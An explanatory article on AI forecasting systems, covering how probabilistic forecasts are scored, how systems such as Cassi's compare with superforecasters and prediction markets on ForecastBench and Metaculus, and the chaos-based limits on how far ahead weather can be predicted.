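# AI systems that forecast the future, and whether acting on their forecasts gives a strategic advantage

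## What a forecast is and how it is scored

An AI forecasting system is a language model that gives probabilities for future events such as elections, wars, price movements and policy changes. It usually has search tools and follows a fixed procedure. These systems have improved quickly. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best of them now score almost the same as the most accurate human forecasters on one public test, though on different questions. Whether a person, firm or state gains by acting on such forecasts depends first on what they can learn from a probability. The ideas needed to answer that are older than AI and come mostly from meteorology, statistics and psychology.

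Suppose a government asks an AI forecasting system how likely a neighbouring power is to blockade the country's main port within 90 days, and the system answers 12%. The cabinet must decide whether to stockpile fuel and medicine, which is expensive.

If the system is sound, events to which it gives a 12% chance happen about 12 times in 100. After 90 days the port has either been blockaded or not, but neither outcome settles whether 12% was the right number, because a single event can refute only an answer of 0% or 100%. A blockade would be some evidence in favour of a rival who had said 40%, since the rival gave it more than three times the probability, but evidence of that strength becomes decisive only when it accumulates over many questions.

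A numerical probability is still much better than a verbal forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that forecasters whose predictions seem wrong tend to say the event almost happened or will still happen. A probability with a deadline removes those excuses if someone keeps a record.

However, the record cannot consist of repeated trials of the same blockade. As Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) write in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, "History only unfolds once", and even the closest precedents differ from the current case. The cabinet therefore trusts the 12% because of how the system did on other questions, about other countries and often about other subjects. A system could have an excellent overall record and still forecast naval crises poorly.

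### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When a calibrated forecaster says 70% on many occasions, the event happens about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Meteorologists, who worked out much of this theory, call their measures of the two reliability and resolution.

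A forecaster can have the first quality and none of the second. For example, three imaginary forecasters estimated in advance the probability that each of 200 maritime disputes would lead to a blockade, and 24 of the disputes, or 12%, did.

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Blockades that followed | Calibrated? | Tells disputes apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12% for all 200 disputes | 24 of 200 (12%) | Yes | No |
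| Sorting | 75% for 20 disputes, 5% for the other 180 | 15 of 20 (75%), 9 of 180 (5%) | Yes | Yes |
| Overconfident | 100% for the same 20 disputes, 0% for the other 180 | 15 of 20 (75%), 9 of 180 (5%) | No | Yes |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which disputes are dangerous. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* calls such a forecaster "uninformed". Weather services make the same kind of forecast when they quote the historical average for a date. As Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) notes, these averages are calibrated by construction, but they often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely instead of concentrating it.

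A government can save money by following the sorting forecaster instead of the constant one. Suppose a blockade costs 100 million without a stockpile, and a stockpile costs 10 million and prevents that entire loss without changing the chance of a blockade. Stockpiling then lowers the expected cost whenever the probability of a blockade is above 10%. A government that follows the constant forecaster stockpiles in all 200 disputes and spends 2,000 million. If it follows the sorting forecaster, it stockpiles 20 times and suffers nine blockades unprepared, for a total cost of 1,100 million. With perfect knowledge, it would have spent 240 million.

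The overconfident forecaster's forecasts lead to the same actions here, and so to the same total cost. But if a stockpile costs only 4 million, a 5% chance justifies one. The sorting forecaster's client then stockpiles for every dispute and spends 800 million. The overconfident forecaster's client, told 0% for 180 disputes, doesn't stockpile for those and pays 980 million in total. Poor calibration does harm when it puts a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold for acting, so a user may not notice it until they face such a decision.

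Poor reliability is also easier to correct than poor resolution. Anyone with the overconfident forecaster's record can replace each "100%" with 75% and each "0%" with 5%, and reproduce the sorting forecaster's forecasts exactly. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state as a general rule that statistical correction can restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. The correction requires a long enough record and a forecaster whose habits stay the same.

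### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A score combines both qualities in one number. The usual choice for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and yᵢ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then over N questions

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 12% scores 0.0144 if there is no blockade and 0.7744 if there is one, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. In the table, the constant forecaster scores 0.106, the sorting forecaster 0.062 and the overconfident forecaster 0.070. Siegert's paper gives a short derivation of the standard decomposition of these scores, in which the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term that depends only on how common the event is. That last term is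 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.106, for all three forecasters. The sorting and overconfident forecasters both get a credit of 0.044, but the overconfident one also has a penalty of 0.0085.

The score takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. His aim, set out in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was to stop forecasters from "hedging", that is, from announcing whatever suited the scoring system in place of what they thought would happen. (His version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the scale in use now.) The proof that his score removes the temptation takes a few lines. Let q be the forecaster's true belief and p the probability she states. By her own lights the event happens with probability q, at a score of (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, at a score of p². So she expects

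q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so her stated forecast does not affect it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. She therefore minimises her expected score only by stating her true belief.

Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Some plausible alternatives lack it. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, for example, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q). For any q below one half, this is smallest at p = 0, so a forecaster who believed there was a 12% chance of blockade would do best to report 0%, leaving the cabinet unaware of the risk.

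The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about getting a low average score. It also shows that a small misreport raises that score very little. Someone who believes the probability is 12% but reports 5% adds only (0.07)², or 0.0049, to their expected score per question. If 12% is correct, it takes roughly 350 unrelated questions of this kind before the expected gap between the two forecasts' average scores reaches twice its standard error.

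The other common strictly proper score is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, it is

−ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The two scores differ most on rare events. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The overconfident forecaster, who gave 0% to nine blockades that then took place, receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. This severity is also a drawback, because a single careless 0% for an event that happens makes a forecaster's average score infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

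Gneiting and Raftery describe how a proper score for yes/no questions adds up the losses of many imagined decision-makers, each with a different probability threshold for acting. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. A government that would act on a 1% chance of catastrophe therefore has reason to distrust a ranking of forecasters by Brier score alone.

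### The Brier Index

Squared probabilities are hard to read, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test of AI forecasting named ForecastBench, now reports a rescaled figure. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, always saying 50% scores 50, and being certain and wrong every time scores 0. Harford reports an index of 68.9 for superforecasters, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 (1 − 0.689 = 0.311, which is then squared). By his illustration, a forecaster would score 68.9 by saying 68.9% for every event that went on to happen and 31.1% for every event that did not.

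The index is not the percentage of correct answers, though it is easy to mistake for one. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is on the right side every time but scores only 51. The index is also not strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in March 2026 after two readers objected to their original claim. On a single question, it reduces to the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, which creates the bad incentive already described. Over hundreds of questions, this distortion becomes negligible. ForecastBench applies the formula only after averaging the Brier scores, so the index ranks forecasters the same way the average Brier score does.

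A more serious problem is that the score depends on the questions. The constant forecaster in the table, which gives every dispute the same probability, has a Brier Index of 67.5 because blockades are rare and a low probability is usually nearly right. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing scores across different sets of questions mixes up the forecaster's performance with how predictable the events were. ForecastBench therefore adjusts its scores for difficulty, so its 68.9 can't be compared directly with the constant forecaster's 67.5. An unadjusted score means little without the score of a simple baseline on the same questions.

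### Superforecasters and prediction markets

The human standard of comparison comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Harford, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about the course of the cold war, and he began to collect predictions that he could check. His 2005 book covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later cautioned that the study had promised the experts anonymity and gave them little reason to do their best. From 2011, the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament that did give forecasters an incentive to do well, and measured their accuracy with Brier scores. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won it, in part by picking out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year and grouping them in elite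 teams. Their results did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if these people had merely been lucky. A superforecaster is a person identified by tournament results as among the most accurate human forecasters. It is less clear how much of the skill is innate, because the elite teams also gave their members company, practice and a flattering title. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

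Prediction markets developed separately, among economists, and Tetlock's team tested them alongside its other methods. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Someone who puts the chance of a blockade at 12% and finds the contract on sale for 8 cents expects to make 4 cents by buying it, and her purchase pushes the price up. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) found in *Prediction Markets* that the resulting forecasts were typically fairly accurate. The economist Charles Manski objected that little theory supported reading a price as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that, under a broad class of models, the price is close to the traders' average belief, with the gap depending on how risk-averse they are and how their beliefs are distributed.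 Mellers and colleagues report that, in the tournament, the best method of polling forecasters and combining their answers often did as well as the markets or better.

### Ignorance, irreducible uncertainty and the superintelligent forecaster

The cabinet's 12% could describe two different situations. In the first, the neighbouring power's leaders have already decided, but the forecaster does not know what they chose. A well-placed spy could find out and move the forecast to near 0% or 100%. In the second, the leaders have not decided, and their choice will depend on whether two ships happen to collide in the seventh week. No spy could discover their choice, because they have not made it yet. Irreducible uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty about an outcome that no available information or reasoning could remove, and the rest is ignorance.

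Neither a forecast's probability nor its score is enough to tell how much of the uncertainty is chance and how much is missing knowledge. The base-rate term in the Brier score is called "uncertainty" in the technical literature, but it measures only how well a forecaster would do by always quoting the average. The sorting forecaster scored 0.062 on the same 200 disputes where the constant forecaster scored 0.106, so at least 0.044 of the constant forecaster's error came from missing knowledge. The table does not show whether the remaining 0.062 can be reduced. A better forecaster may be able to split the group of 180 disputes further, and each such success would show that some of what had looked like chance was missing knowledge. Failure to improve is weaker evidence that the rest is chance, since the right information may not have been found yet.

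A superintelligent forecaster is a hypothetical system that forecasts far better than any human or team on nearly every subject. Its forecasts would still be probabilities. It would more often give 3% or 90% where today's forecasters give 12% or 60%, and it would remain well calibrated at those extremes. On some questions it would study everything available and still give 12%, and about 12 in 100 of those events would happen. With its help, the 200 disputes would cost somewhere between the sorting forecaster's 1,100 million and the 240 million of perfect knowledge, depending on how much of the remaining uncertainty was due to ignorance.

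## How accurate AI forecasting systems are

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing tests, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench and the FutureEval tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. They differ in who the human forecasters were and in whether participants received a prediction market's price with the question, and having that price greatly affects the results.

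### Inside one system

In July 2026, a company named Cassi AI had the top-ranked system on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the system's stages, illustrated here with invented details for the cabinet's question about a blockade within 90 days.

A language model first breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how often the neighbouring power has closed shipping lanes before and where its fleet is now. It then writes search queries for them, and the system retrieves current material, which it needs because the model's training data ends months before the day of the forecast. Next the system filters the results for relevance and recency. A two-year-old report of naval exercises off the port would make the forecast worse if the model treated it as current.

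Several language models then work from the remaining material, and each gives a probability with reasons. If four models give 6%, 9%, 12% and 30%, the median is 10.5%. Cassi's system instead uses another language model to analyse the reasoning behind the forecasts and produce the final one. That model can disregard the 30% if it rests on that old report, but the final forecast should move towards 30% if it rests on a call-up of naval reserves that the other three models left out. A final model that assesses the reasoning badly could discard the one forecast that was right.

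*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system of similar design, describes two further features. The search is "agentic", meaning that the model decides after each result what to look for next. A statistical correction then adjusts the final probability, since language models have systematic habits, such as hedging towards 50%. The usual form of this correction, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of the forecast p:

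corrected log-odds = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer estimates a and b from a record of resolved questions. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 12% becomes about 5%, 70% becomes about 78%, and 50% does not change. The correction improves calibration but not discrimination.

A forecasting system's accuracy depends on both its language model and the procedure built around it. Metaculus, which calls AI forecasting systems "bots", enters plain ones in its own tournaments for comparison. They typically run an internet search, use a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five forecasts from one model. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the best plain bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in early 2026. It fell from the top 2% of the field to about the top 10%, so elaborate procedures now help more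 than they did. The model's reasoning setting also matters. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that were identical except for this setting, and the bot with the higher setting scored better in every pair.

Developers also improve their systems by testing them on questions that have already resolved. They give the system only documents from before some past date, collect its forecasts, compare them with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. As the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out, people can't do this because they can't wipe their memory of the outcome. The company FutureSearch writes in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* that it did most of the work behind its high rankings this way. Some companies also train their own models. Torchcast, whose three submissions led ForecastBench's early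 rankings in July 2026, told the Forecasting Research Institute that it combines models it has trained with commercial ones, but the system's design is proprietary.

Questions that have already resolved are useful for developing a forecasting system but unreliable for testing it, because the system may have seen the answers. Its training data may extend beyond the supposed date of the forecast, or a web page that looks old may contain a later edit. *AIA Forecaster* claims accuracy equal to that of superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111, but this result comes from ForecastBench rounds that had already resolved. Its live test had only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

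### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench, which is designed to rule out such leaks by using only questions about the future. A new round of 500 questions now appears every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public time series such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent incidents. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from September 2025, including whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of that month and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute scores the two types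 separately and averages the results.

In October 2025 the best language model on the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By May 2026 AI systems had caught up on dataset questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters overall, and that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no identified system had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because many of them require judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions call for looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which language models do very well.

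The claim of overall parity rests on a statistical test. For each system, the institute calculated how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is small enough to reject equal accuracy, but a modest real gap would often produce similar p-values, so a "statistically indistinguishable" result does not establish that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI outperformance.

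It also reported that 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and shows new systems about ten days after they enter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. The institute's own analysis, however, found the early results fairly stable. Some of the 17 will probably drop back, but an increase from one to 17 in three months is hard to explain as noise.

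The comparison's main weakness is its age. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) still cited the July announcement as the evidence for parity on 19 November, so the new results had apparently not come out by then.

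### Good Judgment's objections

A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, published a rebuttal. Cheap AI systems that forecast equally well would threaten its business, but its arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a two-year-old snapshot of human performance. This probably favours the AI systems. Superforecasters have better tools than they did in 2024, including AI, which Good Judgment now uses throughout its work, but nobody has measured how much better they would do today.

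Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which improved accuracy in controlled experiments. However, the human score on ForecastBench is the median of 39 people's forecasts, and a median is usually more accurate than most of the individuals in it. A reader commenting on the institute's October 2025 post argued that it was therefore unfair to compare a single model with a crowd. That objection applies much less to Cassi's system, which combines models. Good Judgment's complaint still holds, because a median captures none of the benefit of discussion.

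Good Judgment's third objection is that some of the market questions are dataset questions "in market clothing". Two of the institute's own examples were whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both can be largely answered from sports databases and climate records. Superforecasters had voiced similar doubts in a survey by the institute in February 2026. This may be the most important objection for the cabinet, because few of the market questions may resemble a naval crisis.

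Good Judgment asks whether the systems make their own forecasts or just repeat market prices. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

### How much the market price contributes

Dominus (2026) tried to answer this in *The Copier Line*, an independent forum post that uses ForecastBench's public data. The post was not peer reviewed, but Dominus published the code and explained the method in detail.

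On every market question, ForecastBench shows participants the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The scoring rule uses a newer price, from the due date itself. If p is the forecast, m the market price on the due date and y the outcome (1 or 0), then

adjusted score = average of [(p − y)² − (m − y)²]

A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Anyone who submitted the due-date price would score zero. Copying the older price from the prompt would score about +0.0076, because that price is less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767).

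On market questions in August 2026, copying the older price from the prompt would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index. Dominus calls this score the copier line. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than the copier line.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries differed significantly from the market by resampling the entry's questions 2,000 times. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The correction is necessary because, with 527 tests, some entries will look impressive by luck.

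One of the method's three weaknesses is that the post says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, while the test's adjusted score uses the due-date price, which is ten days newer and harder to beat. Against the older price, fewer of the 442 would have lost, and the leaders' margins would be wider.

The test could also hardly have detected a lone winner. With 527 entries, a lone winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but 2,000 resamples cannot produce one below 0.0005. More resamples would not have made either of the two strongest entries pass, since their uncorrected p-values were 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters.

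The third weakness is the argument that these two p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both entries in advance. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited before there were any results. But the institute named Cassi's system because it topped the table on largely the same questions, and the top entry out of hundreds is usually lucky as well as good. The data therefore give strong evidence that most entries make the market's forecast worse, moderate evidence that the superforecasters improved on it (from 57 questions in a single round), and somewhat weaker evidence that Cassi's system improves on it.

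Plain models do very badly without the price. The institute runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus finds a typical Brier Index of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. These models lack the search tools of the competitive systems, so their score without the price is weak evidence of how Cassi's system would do without it. Companies that enter their own systems don't make this paired comparison.

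Many of the prices also leave little room for improvement, because about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Entries did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, which are also the ones where a government or a firm would most want help.

A system can be less accurate than the market and still contain information that the market lacks. *AIA Forecaster* reports this pattern on heavily traded prediction markets: its system did worse than the market's forecast, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. The arithmetic behind such results is simple. For a forecast p, a market price m and an outcome y,

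((p + m)/2 − y)² = ½(p − y)² + ½(m − y)² − ¼(p − m)²

The last term improves the average's score when the two forecasts disagree. Suppose the system's Brier score is 0.12, the market's is 0.11, and they typically differ by 20 percentage points. Their average then scores 0.115 − 0.01, or 0.105, which is better than either. If the system merely repeats the price, averaging gains nothing. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, finds that frontier language models added almost nothing to the price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that newer models added no more than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The two findings are compatible if the extra information comes from the search and the procedure built around the model,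 though neither work tests this directly.

The Financial Times ran a small test of the same issue in July 2026, using US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on decisions since November 2024, with controls to keep the system from knowing the outcomes. The system did only as well as the market. According to its written reasons for one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and the newspaper concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

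Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they stayed at 100% for a rate cut, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. They were right, but when the event happens, a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier score, and a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets the worst possible score. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the whole test covers little more than a dozen decisions. The test usefully illustrates how an AI system can match a market by following it, but it is poor evidence about who forecasts interest rates best.

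### Matched contests on Metaculus

FutureEval avoids several of these difficulties. In most seasons of the tournament, a team of professional forecasters (ten in 2026) answers the same new questions as the bots. Metaculus selects the professionals for their record on its platform. They can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which are hidden from the bots. The questions come without market prices, although entrants may look for them. The human forecasts are therefore current and come from people working as a team, as Good Judgment asked.

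To pick the opposing team, Metaculus ranks the bots on a separate set of questions and takes the top ten. It combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions. If the bots gave probability b to what actually happened and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(b / h)

Zero means the AI systems and the professionals did equally well, and a negative number means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) posted the latest figures on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

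| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, on a geometric average (for example, 57% where the professionals said 70%). A score of −0.26 means about 0.26% lower. Almost all the improvement came between mid-2025 and early 2026. No professionals took part in the autumn 2025 tournament, so it isn't clear whether the bots improved steadily or in one jump.

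The summer gap of 0.26 between the professionals and the bots is nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two groups are equally accurate. The gap and p-value imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either group could be a few points better. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance.

In spring 2026 the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the average difference between the teams was close to zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots were ahead on numerical questions, such as the price of petrol, and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice ones. Wilson warns against reading much into these differences because there were only 99 questions. Timing may have helped the bots slightly, since they answered in the last 90 minutes of the professionals' three-day window, when the most recent news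 was available.

Individual AI systems are less accurate than the team. In the summer's individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The team's score may not apply to a single system that a government buys.

In July 2026, Good Judgment could still describe professional forecasters as leading AI systems "by a large margin" in every competition. In the next results Metaculus published, that lead had shrunk to almost nothing. The company's remaining argument is about the range of questions. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and a system that matches professionals in forecasting this spring's car deliveries may not match them in forecasting what an alliance will look like in five years.

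### The Metaculus Cup

The most widely reported success came in a less rigorous test. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Its questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and what the price of Brent crude would be. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

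A forecasting cup is a weak test of whether machines forecast better than the best humans. Entry is voluntary, so the strongest forecasters may not take part. The Hindustan Times reports hundreds of entrants, and coming first among so many takes luck as well as skill. Even between two teams of ten, FutureEval's 99 questions in spring 2026 left a margin of error of 3.6 points, and individual results vary more than team results. The scoring also rewards constant updating, because points go to those whose forecasts are closest for longest. Updating constantly is easy for a bot but takes a person a good deal of time.

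*Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, likewise compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Still, luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one, and FutureEval's matched comparison also suggests that the AIs' success isn't just luck.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts can be accurate overall but consistently wrong on one subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters have tended to expect progress in AI later than it came, including progress in AI forecasting itself.

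In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute quoted both in October 2025, and nine months later it announced that AI had probably matched top human forecasters. The essayist who works with Preseen wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he changed his mind a year later. He had doubted that the models could produce new insights until they solved important open problems in mathematics.

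In February 2026 the institute published a survey that asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. At the time, superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on market questions, but by July Cassi's system had passed them on those questions. The evidence so far supports only a draw between AI and the superforecasters, so none of the three medians has been proved wrong, but 2030 and 2033 now look far too late.

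Simple extrapolation did better. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend in ForecastBench scores in a straight line and projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement came four months before the central date. Trend lines are not always this helpful. Extending FutureEval's first four scores in mid-2025 would have suggested that the bots were not catching up at all. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would pass its professionals by mid-2027. It based that projection on plain bots with a standard prompt, so it is neither confirmed nor refuted by the near tie that the best custom-built bots achieved as a team in the summer.

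These cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they all concern the same burst of improvement in 2025 and 2026. A single fast year would make all of these forecasts look too slow. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. Alexander predicted in November 2026 that ordinary chatbots, which he estimated were about six months behind the specialised systems, would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. If they don't, his forecast will have been too optimistic.

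One likely cause of the lateness is that forecasters lean towards the status quo, which is usually right because most things change slowly. Metaculus gives its plain bots the same advice, in a prompt that says "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". On a subject that changes as fast as AI has, this advice produces forecasts that are too cautious, and a system that follows it may well repeat the human error. A government that uses such a system to forecast how soon a rival will have some new AI capability should check the answer against the recent trend and the system's record on earlier AI questions.

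## How far ahead any system could see

AI systems and the best human forecasters now score about the same on questions that resolve within months. Either both are close to the limit of what anyone can know in advance, or AI systems will keep improving past the human level. Which is true depends on how much of the remaining error is irreducible. Meteorologists have studied that question for more than 60 years and can say roughly how many days ahead the weather can be predicted. There is much less evidence about the limits of predicting politics or individual lives.

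### Chaos and the cost of a longer horizon

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures the system's present state with a small error e₀, and the error doubles every d days. After t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E, such as the typical difference between two days picked at random from the same season. Solving e(T) = E gives the horizon T:

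T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

If errors double every d days, measuring k times more precisely extends the forecast horizon by d × log₂ k days. With a doubling time of two days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement adds about 20 days (2 × 9.97), and the next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement. An extra year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise. No instrument could come close to that, since even the Earth is only about 10²² times as wide as a proton.

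The same arithmetic would limit a superintelligent forecaster. It could correct mistakes in its model of the system and choose better what to measure, but it couldn't work out unmeasured decimal places by reasoning alone.

*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why the weather may be harder still to predict. The formula sets no upper limit on T, so a forecaster with precise enough measurements could predict any distance ahead. This holds for the three-equation model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. But in 1969 Lorenz studied fluids that move on many scales at once, and concluded that some of them have a horizon that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Errors about the position of a storm system double roughly every three days. Errors about a single cloud double faster, and errors about the eddies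 inside it faster still. More detailed measurement leaves only errors at smaller scales, but those grow fastest and soon spread to the larger ones.

Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for 7 days. If the boxes are half as wide, the remaining errors grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only 3.5 days. Halving them again adds 1.75 days. The total can never exceed

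7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

however small the boxes become. Palmer noted that nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. The popular version of the idea, in which a butterfly in Brazil causes a tornado in Texas, is more doubtful. A letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* argues that friction between molecules would damp out the flap of a wing, but it treats this as a separate matter from the sensitivity of forecasts to their starting point.

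### Tests of the two-week limit

In 2019, forecasts of large weather systems outside the tropics were useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days three decades earlier. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated how much further ahead forecasts could be useful. They ran a leading weather model several times from starting states that differed by a tenth of current measurement error, and assumed the model was perfect. After 15 days, the runs were barely more alike than random days from the same season. One run predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe on a date that was in fact severely cold.

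They concluded that a tenfold reduction in starting error would extend forecasts by up to five days, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 1.5 days in the formula above. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method, and the team responded in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020). The experiment shows how errors grow in a model, and the real atmosphere may behave differently.

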